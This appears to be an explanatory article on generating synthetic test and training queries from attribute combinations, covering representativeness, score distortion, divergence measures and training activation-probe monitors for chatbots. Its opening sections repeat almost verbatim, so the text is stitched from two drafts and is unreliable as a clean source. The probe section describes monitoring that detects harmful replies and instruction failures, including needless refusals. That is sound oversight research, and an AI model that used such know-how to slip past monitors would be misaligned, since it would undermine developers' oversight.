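# Generating test and training prompts from user attributes, and checking them against real users

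## How queries are generated from combinations of attributes

A synthetic query is a prompt or question that a language model writes to stand in for one from a user. Developers of chatbots, search assistants and similar systems use synthetic queries to test their products and train their models. In a common version of the method, the developer lists attributes that vary between queries, such as who is asking, what that person wants and how much they explain, and gives each attribute a list of possible values. An attribute combination consists of one value for each attribute, and a language model writes a query to fit it. The model and its instructions together are called the generator.

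This method can fill a test set with every kind of request the developer thinks of, but it doesn't show how often real users make each kind, and the model's wording may differ greatly from theirs. Either problem can make a weak system look strong or lead developers to rank two systems in the wrong order.

Teams can generate queries when they lack suitable ones from real users. A new product has no user queries to draw on. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes a circular problem in which a team needs data to improve its product but needs a decent product to attract the users who would supply the data. Other teams have logs they aren't allowed to read. *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who wants to test a toxicity filter for a customer-support chatbot but can't use the customers'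 conversations because of privacy rules. Even a large, accessible log can contain very few of the cases that matter most. *Generating Synthetic Data for LLM Evaluation* (Husain, posting as hamelsmu) recommends synthetic queries for failures that are rare but have a high impact.

Not all practitioners trust the method. Santillán Cooper and colleagues interviewed five of their co-workers at IBM, and only one frequently used synthetic data to extend a client's test examples. The other four kept it out of final evaluations or saw it as a last resort. One of them called it a "copy of a copy", since each round of generation can amplify the previous round's biases.

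### From suspected failures to a list of combinations

Husain and Shankar begin their recipe in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?* (2025) by warning that developers who simply ask a model for test queries get generic, repetitive ones.

Filice, Karnin and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana*, had one model write 2,019 questions about coronavirus papers under a fixed instruction and another 2,019 from attribute combinations. They counted the distinct grammatical patterns in the questions' opening words and found 573 with the fixed instruction and 1,248 with the attribute combinations. Most of the added variety came from attributes of the question, such as whether it is phrased as a sentence or as search keywords. Attributes of the user added little, but the comparison is uneven because there were only four kinds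 of user and 32 combinations of question attributes.

Husain and Shankar advise choosing attributes based on hypotheses about where the system will fail. They say developers who have no such hypotheses should use the product heavily, or get friends to use it, until they do. In *Generate Synthetic Data*, a version of the recipe for coding agents, hamelsmu suggests starting with three attributes and adding others only when the first results reveal a new kind of failure.

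Take a health assistant that is about to launch. Its developers suspect that it talks to doctors and worried relatives in the same way, that it is unreliable on medicines, and that it answers at once when it ought to ask for a missing fact. These suspicions lead to three attributes with three values each:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Role | patient, family caregiver, clinician |
| Intent | find the cause of a symptom, choose or check a medicine, understand a test result |
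| Information completeness | complete, partial, bare |

Information completeness is how much of the information needed for a good answer the user includes in the query. Two studies support including it as an attribute. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used interviews and a trial in which people asked a chatbot their own health questions, and found that the chatbot often had to draw out details that people would not volunteer or know to share. In the randomized study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, language models did well on medical scenarios by themselves, but members of the public who used them judged the urgency of a case no better than a control group did and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. One reason was that users gave the models incomplete information.

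A team with no logs of its own can take intents from other people's logs. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) turned recurring health questions from Google's Gemini app into templates, such as "Is it safe to take MEDICATION with my CONDITION?"

In the next step of Husain and Shankar's recipe, the developer writes 20 combinations by hand, which forces them to think about who would really ask what. A language model then extends the list. The health example has only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, which leaves only seven for the model to add. Six attributes with five values each would give 15,625 combinations, and the 20 handwritten ones would be a small starting set.

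Husain and Shankar describe two ways to extend the list. A program can produce every combination and a model can then filter out those that make no sense, or the model can propose combinations directly. Producing every combination guarantees that rare ones are included before filtering, and it works well when most combinations are possible. It is wasteful when many are impossible. For example, adding "age of the patient" to the health example will produce combinations in which an infant types the question. Combinations proposed directly by the model are more realistic, but they tend to be generic and leave out unusual cases.

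I would expect the filter to need watching too.

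## How queries are generated from combinations of attributes

A synthetic query is a prompt or question that a language model writes to stand in for one from a user. Developers of chatbots, search assistants and similar systems use synthetic queries to test their products and to train the models inside them. In a common method, the developer lists attributes that vary between queries, such as who is asking, what they want and how much they explain, and gives each attribute a list of possible values. An attribute combination consists of one value for each attribute, and a language model writes a query to fit it. The model and its instructions together are called the generator.

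This method can fill a test set with every kind of request the developer thinks of. But it doesn't show how often real users make each kind, and the model may word requests very differently from how they would. Either problem can make a weak system look strong or rank a worse system above a better one.

A new product has no queries from real users, which are the obvious alternative to generated ones. Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, describes the problem as circular because a team needs data to improve its product, and needs a decent product to attract the users who would supply the data. Other teams have logs but aren't allowed to read them. Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, give the example of an engineer who wants to test a toxicity filter for a customer-support chatbot but can't use the customers'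 conversations because of privacy rules. Even a long, accessible log can contain very few of the most important cases. Husain, posting as hamelsmu, in *Generating Synthetic Data for LLM Evaluation*, recommends synthetic queries for failures that are rare but have a high impact.

Not all practitioners trust the method. Santillán Cooper and colleagues interviewed five of their co-workers at IBM, and only one often used synthetic data to extend a client's examples. The other four kept it out of final evaluations or saw it as a last resort. One of them called it a "copy of a copy" because each round of generation can amplify the biases of the previous round.

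### From suspected failures to a list of combinations

Husain and Shankar begin their method in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?* (2025) by warning that simply asking a model for test queries produces generic, repetitive ones.

Filice, Karnin and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana*, had a model write 2,019 questions about coronavirus papers under a fixed instruction, and the same number from attribute combinations. The first five words of each question followed one of 573 distinct grammatical patterns under the fixed instruction, compared with 1,248 for the attribute combinations. On their other measures of variety, most of the gain came from attributes of the question, such as whether it looks like a sentence or like search keywords. Attributes of the user added little, but the comparison is uneven because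 there were only four kinds of user and 32 combinations of question attributes.

Husain and Shankar advise choosing attributes from hypotheses about where the system will fail. They advise developers who have no such hypotheses to use the product heavily, or get friends to use it, until they do. *Generate Synthetic Data*, hamelsmu's version of the recipe for coding agents, suggests starting with three attributes and adding others only when the first results reveal failures related to them.

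Take a health assistant that is about to launch. Its developers suspect that it talks to doctors and worried relatives in the same way, that it is unreliable on medicines, and that it answers at once when it ought to ask for a missing fact. These suspicions lead to three attributes with three values each:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Role | patient, family caregiver, clinician |
| Intent | find the cause of a symptom, choose or check a medicine, understand a test result |
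| Information completeness | complete, partial, bare |

Information completeness is how much of the information needed for a good answer the user states in the query. Research on real users supports including it as an attribute. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) watched people ask chatbots their own health questions, and concluded that a chatbot has to ask for details because people may not volunteer them or know that they matter. In the randomized study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, language models did well on medical scenarios by themselves, but members of the public who used them judged the urgency of a case no better than a control group and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. One reason was that users gave the models incomplete information.

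A team without its own logs can take intents from another product's logs. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) turned recurring health questions from Google's Gemini app into templates, such as "Is it safe to take MEDICATION with my CONDITION?"

The next step in the recipe is to write 20 combinations by hand, which makes the developer think about who would really ask what. A language model then extends the list. The health example has only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, so writing 20 by hand leaves only seven for the model to add. With six attributes of five values each, there would be 15,625 combinations, and the 20 handwritten ones would be a small starting set.

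Husain and Shankar describe two ways to extend the list. The developer can take every combination and have a model filter out those that make no sense, or ask the model to propose combinations directly. Taking every combination guarantees that rare ones are included before filtering, and it works well when most combinations are possible. It is wasteful when many are impossible. For example, adding "age of the patient" to the health example would produce combinations in which an infant writes the question. Direct proposals are more realistic, but they tend to be generic and leave out unusual cases.

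If the model filtering the combinations removes those that seem unlikely, it may remove the rare ones that the full list was meant to include. It is safer to have the model reject only impossible combinations.

Another weakness of direct proposals is that language models are bad at sticking to proportions. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked six models for 1,000 image prompts each, one per call. Each prompt had to describe a person in a coat, and the instructions gave the target share of each gender, ethnicity and coat color. In GPT-4o's prompts, 75% of the people were male, against a target of 49.5%, and none were Hispanic, against a target of 20%. In Llama 4's prompts, 97% of the people were female. In Llama 3.3's prompts, 96% of the coats were green, though the instructions called for seven colors in equal numbers. The calls shared no context,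 so a model could not adjust later prompts to correct for earlier ones.

Asking for everything in one response helped only a little. In a separate test with numbers, Zhao and colleagues had 11 models draw 1,000 values from each of 15 standard probability distributions in a single response, and the median model passed the statistical check on 7% of the distributions. These models are older than the best ones at the end of 2026, but avoiding the problem takes little effort anyway, because ordinary code can draw the combinations at random and leave only the writing to the model.

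### From a combination to a query

Husain and Shankar have the model write the queries in a separate prompt, because generating combinations and queries together makes the phrasing repetitive. The template from hamelsmu briefly describes the product, lists the values, includes one handwritten query as an example and asks for another that a user might realistically type. For the health assistant, one full combination and a query for it could look like this:

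> Role: family caregiver. Intent: choose or check a medicine. Information completeness: partial.
>
> "my mom gets bad headaches and she's already on blood pressure pills, what can she take?"

The query mentions the blood pressure pills but doesn't name them, and it leaves out the mother's age, her other conditions and how long the headaches have lasted. A complete version would state all of these. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) gives a good example of a bare version, "What should I take for a headache?" The wording is clear, but the right answer depends on facts about the patient that the question omits.

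The role has also disappeared. A patient or a nurse could type those same words, so several of the 27 combinations may produce nearly the same query. This makes it harder to check faithfulness, meaning whether a query matches its combination with nothing dropped, added or reversed. A reader can verify that a query is bare, but often can't tell who is supposed to have written it.

hamelsmu instructs developers to discard generated queries that sound awkward, don't reflect their combination of attributes, or are too similar to each other. Developers can also have a model rate each query's realism from 1 to 5 and drop those below 3. They then run the remaining queries through the whole system and save a trace of each run, which records every step from the input to the final answer. Husain and Shankar consider about 100 varied traces a useful start and recommend that the developer personally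 annotate at least 30 of them.

A query can also read well but fail to create the scenario it was written for. Husain worked on a real-estate assistant, and one of the test scenarios was a property search with no matches. A query for that scenario is useful only if the search returns nothing, so the team kept a test database with known listings. For the health assistant, someone with medical training similarly needs to check whether a "partial" query lacks a fact that would change the answer. AI Evals FAQ's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025) names medicine as a field where synthetic data often lacks subtlety and edge cases, and where manual validation is difficult.

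### Coverage and representativeness

Suppose the developers generate four queries for each of the 27 combinations, 108 in all. The set has good coverage because it includes every kind of case on their list, however rare, but it is not necessarily representative. A set is representative to the extent that each kind of query appears in it as often, and in the same form, as in real traffic. If the assistant fails on 30 of the 108 queries, the developers have 30 failures to examine, but they can't conclude that it will fail 28% of its users. Husain and Shankar say that synthetic data cannot show how common a failure is in production.

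In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction, between "support coverage" and "density matching", for personas, which are descriptions of invented people that a model then plays. They argue that a stress test needs coverage because critical failures often come from outliers. A random sample can easily miss them, since a kind of query that makes up one in 1,000 of real traffic has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 108.

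Paglieri and colleagues also argue that covering the full range of users doesn't conflict with matching real frequencies. They gave a personality questionnaire to personas from the generator they had optimized for coverage, and the answers spanned 62.9% of the range found in 1,000 real people. Answers from personas based on US demographic statistics spanned 51.5% and matched the real frequencies less well. These results are encouraging, but they concern questionnaire answers rather than queries, and the optimized personas still missed more than a third of the human range. Paglieri and colleagues also point out that anyone with full coverage can resample afterwards to match a target distribution, but a team with no real traffic doesn't know that distribution.

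The marginal distribution of an attribute ignores all other attributes and gives the share of each value, such as 60% patients, 20% caregivers and 20% clinicians. The joint distribution gives the share of each combination of values. A team can get every marginal right and still get the joint distribution wrong, because attributes tend to go together. For example, clinicians usually know which facts matter and state them, while patients often don't.

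The table below uses invented numbers. In each cell, the left figure is the count per 100 real queries, and the right figure is the count that would result from drawing role and completeness separately, each with shares that exactly match the real queries.

| Role | Complete | Partial | Bare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 3 / 12 | 17 / 18 | 40 / 30 | 60 / 60 |
| Family caregiver | 3 / 4 | 8 / 6 | 9 / 10 | 20 / 20 |
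| Clinician | 14 / 4 | 5 / 6 | 1 / 10 | 20 / 20 |
| Total | 20 / 20 | 30 / 30 | 50 / 50 | 100 / 100 |

All the totals match, but the generated set has ten times as many bare queries from clinicians as it should, and four times as many complete queries from patients. Suppose a system scores 40% on complete queries from patients, perhaps because it handles long lay descriptions poorly, and 90% on everything else. Its true average would be 88.5%, but it would score 84% on the generated set.

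DataMorgana, the tool that Filice and colleagues built, draws each attribute separately, using probabilities that the user sets for its values. The early version they describe does not enforce consistency among the values. Before any later filtering, the marginals match the user's settings and the joint distribution is their product.

Generated queries can also be worded unrealistically, even when the share of each kind is right. With their fixed instruction, Filice and colleagues mostly got long, very specific questions full of technical terms. By contrast, the average user message is 24 tokens long, or somewhat under 20 words, in the 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots that Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected in *What's Up, Doc?*. One of their example messages begins "I feel dizzy, I have runny nose, I can't breathe, I'm bored". A generator given the right combination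 of attributes could easily turn the same complaint into a tidy paragraph with an onset date.

The two errors need different fixes. If the developer knows the real shares, they can correct the generated ones by reweighting, which means counting some queries more than others. Reweighting doesn't change how a query is worded, so it can't fix a tidy paragraph that is supposed to come from someone who is dizzy and bored.

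### How the shares change a score

A system's average score on a test set is the sum, over all kinds of query, of share times score:

$$S = \sum_k w_k \, s_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of queries in the set that are of kind $k$ (the shares add up to 1), and $s_k$ is the system's average score on those queries. A set with the wrong mix of kinds has the wrong values of $w_k$, and unrealistic wording distorts $s_k$.

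In an example with invented numbers, one version of the health assistant, System A, scores 90% on complete queries, 70% on partial ones and 40% on bare ones. Another version, System B, scores lower on complete queries (80%), the same on partial ones (70%) and higher on bare ones (55%).

| Shares of complete / partial / bare queries | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.7% | 68.3% |
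| Real traffic: 20 / 30 / 50 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| A generator's set: 70 / 25 / 5 | 82.5% | 76.3% |

B beats A by 5.5 points on real traffic, but A beats B by more than 6 on the generator's set, where both systems also score far higher than they do on real traffic. Each system's score on each kind of query is the same in both cases, so only the mix of queries accounts for the reversal. A generator that tends to supply every relevant fact, as models may well do unless instructed otherwise, is enough to make the developers ship the wrong version.

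A scores 10 points higher than B on complete queries, 15 points lower on bare ones and the same on the rest, so A comes out ahead overall exactly when complete queries are more than one and a half times as common as bare ones. The developers may not know the real shares of each kind, but they may well know whether their users' queries meet this condition. If one system were better on all three kinds, it would come out ahead whatever the shares.

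Published rankings do change with the mix of prompts. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares search methods that select packaged instructions, or skills, for AI agents. One type of query makes up 774 of its 1,235 test queries. When that type is excluded, a method that merges several rankings comes first on the main measure. When it makes up at least half of the queries, a method that rescores the results with a second model comes first. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) analyzes how language models rank in different categories of prompt. None of the eight Claude models is in the overall top 20, but three are in the top five for one category.

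Weighting every prompt equally is also a choice that affects the results. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that a plain average treats a benchmark's prompts as a random sample of some real use, which they generally aren't. When they tried other weightings on four well-known benchmarks, scores shifted by up to 10% and models moved by up to five places in a ranking of 14. They based their weights on similarities among the prompts, not data on actual use, so the result shows that rankings are sensitive to weighting but not which ranking is right. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that 37.5% of the 3,692 queries in the main set of OpenAI's HealthBench are symptom checks and 19.8% are about medicines. A plain average over that set therefore gives symptom checks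 nearly twice the weight of medicines, whether or not that suits the product under test.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of shares

When real shares are available, a single number can express how far a synthetic set is from them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution $Q$ from a reference distribution $P$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

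With logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits. It is 0 when the distributions are identical. Take real traffic (20/30/50) as the reference $P$ and the generator's set (70/25/5) as $Q$:

$$0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.7} + 0.3 \log_2 \frac{0.3}{0.25} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.05} \approx -0.36 + 0.08 + 1.66 = 1.38$$

Bare queries contribute most of the sum because they are half of real traffic and the generator hardly writes any. With the generator's set as the reference, the result is about 1.03 bits, so readers need to know the direction to interpret a KL figure. KL divergence also becomes infinite if $Q$ gives no share to something that occurs in $P$, as would happen if the generator never wrote a bare query. An infinite value correctly indicates a gap in coverage, but it is awkward to report in a table.

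The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both difficulties. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$, and takes the mean of the results:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

The order of $P$ and $Q$ makes no difference, and the value ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. In the example, $M$ is 45/27.5/27.5, the two KL terms are about 0.23 and 0.29, and the JS divergence is about 0.26 bits. Some software reports the square root, which would be 0.51 here, so comparing figures from different sources requires checking which version each one uses.

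Equal shares are only about 0.02 bits from real traffic, which fits with their ranking system B first. But a larger divergence doesn't always mean a worse decision. A set of only bare queries is about 0.31 bits from real traffic, farther than the generator's set, and it still puts B ahead, by 55% to 40%. This can happen because JS divergence measures only how much the shares differ, not whether the difference favors one of the systems.

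The result also depends on which shares are compared. In the earlier table of roles and completeness, the JS divergence is exactly 0 for role alone and for completeness alone, but about 0.08 bits for the nine combinations of the two. A developer who checked one attribute at a time would miss this difference.

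## Training classifiers on generated text, from news topics to model monitors

A test set needs the same mix of texts as real traffic, or its average score will be wrong. A training set can be useful without matching that mix, although the mix affects what a model learns. In an early trial of attribute combinations, the generated texts were distributed very differently from real ones, but models trained on them still did better than models trained on texts from a simpler prompt.

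In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) trained topic classifiers, small models that sort texts into categories, on texts written by ChatGPT instead of texts labeled by people. The generated texts imitated four real collections: New York Times articles in 26 categories, Amazon reviews in 23, Reddit posts in 45 and questions from the StackExchange forums in 50.

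### From a plain prompt to an attributed one

The researchers compared a plain prompt, SimPrompt, with an attributed one, AttrPrompt. In shortened form, the prompts for a news article were:

| Prompt | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Plain | Write a New York Times article about {topic}. |
| Attributed | Write a New York Times article about {topic}. Focus on {subtopic}. Stay between {minimum} and {maximum} words. Use this style: {style}. Set the story in {location}. |

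The researchers asked ChatGPT which attributes would make articles on a single topic diverse. It suggested seven, including sources, timeliness and multimedia, and they kept four. ChatGPT then proposed ten subtopics for each topic and five writing styles. With six continents and two ranges of length, that made 10 × 5 × 6 × 2 = 600 combinations per topic.

Each generated article is labeled with the topic in its prompt, without anyone reading it, so a subtopic that fits several topics can mislead the classifier. For the topic "economy", ChatGPT proposed the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers, which fits "international business" just as well. An article on this subtopic would train the classifier to assign such texts only to "economy". The researchers therefore asked ChatGPT for the five topics most similar to each topic, and dropped any subtopic that ChatGPT also linked to one of those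 five. This filtering raised the final classifiers' accuracy by 0.9 to 4.4 points.

For each article, a program then drew a random combination of attributes and filled in the prompt. One combination for the topic "federal budget" was defense spending, 30 to 80 words, investigative journalism and North America. The generator mostly followed the prompts. When people checked 100 of the resulting articles, the location matched the prompt in 96%.

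Random draws can still combine values that don't belong together. One published example describes the fallout from a "federal budget proposal" in Japan, which has no federal government.

### Where the news takes place

The plain prompt did not specify a location, and ChatGPT set 68.01% of the articles in North America and 0.69% in Africa. Yu and colleagues estimated these shares with a location classifier trained on the attributed articles. The classifier matched human labels on 82% of a sample of articles from the plain prompt, many of which had no clear location, so the figures are approximate.

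The researchers present this as a bias of the generator, but the real New York Times articles also leaned heavily toward North America, as one would expect. The attributed articles were spread fairly evenly over the six continents, so they were balanced but not representative of the newspaper.

The plain articles didn't reliably match the real ones either. In real articles about tennis, North America came up much more often than Oceania, but in the plain ones it was the other way round.

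### Accuracy with generated and real data

The researchers trained the same small language model, BERT, on plain, attributed and real texts, using equal numbers of each, and tested it on real texts. They also had ChatGPT classify the test texts directly.

| Collection | Plain prompts | Attributed prompts | Real texts | ChatGPT directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 75.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 74.2% |
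| Amazon | 57.3% | 66.1% | 82.2% | 59.6% |
| Reddit | 53.5% | 63.3% | 84.2% | 67.0% |
| StackExchange | 42.9% | 49.0% | 67.6% | 44.7% |

Attributed prompts beat plain ones by about 6 to 10 points on every collection. They closed 70% of the gap between plain prompts and real texts on the news articles, but only 25% to 35% on the other three collections. Chatbot queries have more in common with reviews, posts and forum questions than with edited journalism, so attributed prompts would probably close less of the gap for them than for news.

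Much of the gain comes from variety. When the researchers fixed one attribute at a single value and left the others random, accuracy usually fell. Combining the values that did best individually was clearly worse than choosing values at random. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, helped the plain prompt only a little.

Plain prompts also soon began to produce repetitive text. With only 5% of the spending on ChatGPT, classifiers trained on text from attributed prompts matched or beat those trained on the full set of text from plain prompts on all four datasets.

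Attributes also increased the generator's vocabulary, by 4% on the news articles and about a third on StackExchange, but the real texts still used far more distinct words. The real news articles contained 70,800, those generated without attributes 20,600, and those generated with them 21,400. On StackExchange, the counts were 52,300, 13,300 and 17,800.

The advantage over plain prompts also depends on the generator. *Attributes as Textual Genes* (Han, Liu and Huang, 2025) compared the two kinds of prompt again, with different attributes and two real examples in every prompt. On StackExchange, attributed prompts scored higher than plain ones with GPT-3.5, the model used for the original result (47.9% to 40.2%), but lower with the newer GPT-4o (49.2% to 52.2%). On a task about the relationship between two words in a sentence, attributed prompts scored higher with all four generators. A developer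 with a few real examples and a recent model should therefore test whether attributes help before relying on them.

### Why balance can help training and mislead a test

Yu and colleagues generated equal numbers of texts per topic with both prompts, so balance across topics can't explain why one prompt beat the other. Balance does affect the comparison with real data. The largest topic in the real news training set had 357 times as many articles as the smallest, but the test set had 50 articles for each topic. Rare topics therefore counted as much as common ones in the test, which favors balanced training data. On the four rarest topics, a classifier trained on the attributed articles did better than one trained on the real articles.

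Balance can help because extra examples bring diminishing returns. A classifier trained on 900 examples of one kind of query and 100 of a second kind gains little from one more example of the first, but may gain a lot from one more of the second.

Suppose that 90% of real queries are of a common kind and 10% of a rare kind, and that a classifier's error rate on each kind is $2/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ training examples of that kind. These numbers are invented. The developer has 1,000 examples to divide between the two:

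| Training examples (common / rare) | Error on common kind | Error on rare kind | Average error on real traffic | Average error on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 6.7% | 20.0% | 8.0% | 13.3% |
| 812 / 188 | 7.0% | 14.6% | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| 500 / 500 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.9% |

The best split for real traffic gives the rare kind 18.8% of the examples, nearly twice its share of that traffic. *Representation Matters* (2021) likewise shows, in a more general mathematical model, that the split with the lowest average error can differ from the groups' shares of the population.

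In this example, the classifier trained on fully balanced data has the highest average error of the three on real traffic, but a balanced test would rank it first. The same test would give the 900/100 classifier an error of 13.3%, while its users would see 8.0%.

Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with data from a real trip-planning chatbot. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, they trained classifiers to recognize a user's intent, such as changing a booking. More than half of the real training messages belonged to one intent, and four intents had fewer than 35 messages each. A small Llama model reached 84.3% accuracy when trained on the real messages and 76.5% when trained on generated ones. On macro F1, which counts every intent equally, the generated messages gave the higher score, 0.788 to 0.728. For this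 model, the better training set therefore depends on whether each user or each intent should count equally. With a second classifier, DistilRoBERTa, the real messages gave higher scores on both measures.

Some developers make unrepresentative tests on purpose. In *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026), a program draws the attributes of each patient and document before a model writes the hospital letter. The distributions widen the range of cases to make the benchmark demanding rather than to match real records.

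### Monitors that read a model's internal states

The invented example assumes that training on one kind of query does not help the classifier with the other. If it does help, a developer needs fewer examples, and the share of each kind matters less. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how much it helps.

Developers have used generated text to train other small models besides topic classifiers, including parsers for car searches and activation probes. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation, without changing the model. A probe takes almost no extra compute to run, so a company can use it to monitor every conversation with a deployed chatbot. Developers usually train probes on generated conversations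 because real examples of what a probe should detect tend to be scarce.

Checkervarty trained probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether the assistant's reply could harm a person, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. The tests covered 14 kinds of conversation, four each for the first two concepts and six for instructions. Four language models wrote the training conversations, using two prompts:

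- The general prompt defined the concept, gave one example and asked for new, diverse conversations. It contained nothing about the conversations that the probe would monitor.
- The detailed prompt added a numbered list of the kinds of conversation in the tests, and each request asked for just one of them. For high-stakes situations, the kinds were open-ended chats, clinical documents, dialogues between doctors and patients, and agents that use software tools.

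The detailed prompt in effect varies a single attribute, the kind of conversation, by rotating through its values. Checkervarty wrote it knowing how the tests were built, so it represents a developer who can describe the traffic well.

The results below are AUROCs, averaged over the four generators. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

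| Concept | General, 80 examples | General, 590 examples | Detailed, 80 examples | Detailed, 590 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Instruction followed | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Listing the kinds of conversation helped a lot with instructions, somewhat with high-stakes situations and hardly at all with harmful replies. For the first two concepts in the table, 80 examples worked nearly as well as 590. The instruction probes were far from their best at 80 examples, and with two of the four generators they were still improving at 590.

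These scores don't measure how useful an alarm would be in practice. Every test set contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and AUROC doesn't depend on how common each is. For example, if a hypothetical probe caught 90% of high-stakes conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, about 95% of its alarms would be correct on a balanced test. If only one real conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

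### Coverage and difficulty

Instruction probes may need so much data because each kind of conversation is hard to learn, or because what a probe learns from one kind doesn't carry over to the others. To find out, Checkervarty trained probes for each test in three ways, using only the matching kind of conversation, all kinds mixed together, or all kinds except the matching one. The first two columns of figures below give the half-gain size, which is the number of examples at which a probe has made half of its eventual improvement.

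| Concept | Half-gain size, matching kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Share of the improvement left without the matching kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Instruction followed | 11 | 117 | 67% |

When a probe is trained only on examples of the same kind it is tested on, the three concepts need similar amounts of data, so difficulty explains little of the gap between them. The large differences appear when the kinds are mixed. Almost any high-stakes conversation helps a probe recognize the others, but examples of one way to ignore an instruction do little to help it recognize other ways. A probe that Checkervarty trained on real examples of needless refusals did barely better than chance on every other kind of instruction failure, such as answering an earlier question again. Checkervarty estimates that this lack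 of transfer accounts for 79% of the gap in data needs between instructions and the other two concepts, or 66% when real conversations replace generated ones.

Omitting a value from a list of attributes therefore hurts a probe more for some concepts than for others. A developer who left out clinical documents would probably still get a decent high-stakes probe. Omitting one kind of instruction failure could leave the probe almost unable to detect it.

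Checkervarty offers a rule for estimating the need in advance. The developer lists $K$ kinds of conversation, generates some of each, trains a probe on one kind and tests it on the others. If the resulting AUROC is $T$, the number of mixed examples needed to replace one example of the matching kind is roughly

$$R = 1 + 2(K - 1)(1 - T)$$

$R$ ranges from 1 with perfect transfer ($T = 1$), when any kind will do, to the number of kinds with no transfer ($T = 0.5$). For generated instruction data, $K = 6$ and $T = 0.80$, so the rule gives 3, but the measured figure was between 5 and 6. For real conversations, $T$ was 0.59, and the rule gave 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured figure on 12 of 14 tests with real conversations, but on only 8 of 13 with generated ones. Before launch, a developer has only generated conversations.

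The study covers only three concepts, so other concepts may behave differently. Probes trained on real conversations of the matching kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. Probes trained on generated ones leveled off at typical values between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the concept, and adding more generated conversations didn't close the gap. The generated conversations were of the right kind but evidently differed from real ones in some way that affected the probes' performance.

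### Variety of style

Style is one likely difference between generated and human text. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. Within each group, the average distance in meaning between two essays was almost identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. The average distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models, a difference that a check of topics alone would have missed.

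Abbasiantaeb and colleagues tested whether style attributes help. Their topic attributes included the destination and the number of travelers, and their style attributes described how users write, for example in formal questions, search keywords, blunt commands or slang. They generated 1,000 dialogues under each condition and trained two small classifiers on them. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on the messages from the trip-planning chatbot.

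| Attributes in the prompt | Llama | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| Topic only | 71.5% | 59.5% |
| Topic and style | 72.2% | 67.1% |
| Style only | 75.1% | 66.2% |

Style attributes alone raised the accuracy of both classifiers, while topic attributes alone lowered DistilRoBERTa's. On a public set of dialogues, style alone worked best for both classifiers.

In another experiment, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues trained a classifier entirely on generated data, and its average F1 score on two chosen intents was 0.84. When only those two intents had generated data and the rest had messages from people, the score fell to 0.38. They conclude that the classifier had learned to recognize the two intents by the generator's uniform style, which real users' messages don't share.

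Yu and colleagues suggest adding generated text to rare categories until the training set is balanced. If only those categories contain much machine-written text, the classifier may learn to distinguish machine writing from human writing instead of one topic from another. In their own experiments, they added attributed text to every category of the real data, which avoids this shortcut, and accuracy rose by between 1.7 and 9.3 points.

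### Letting models choose the attributes

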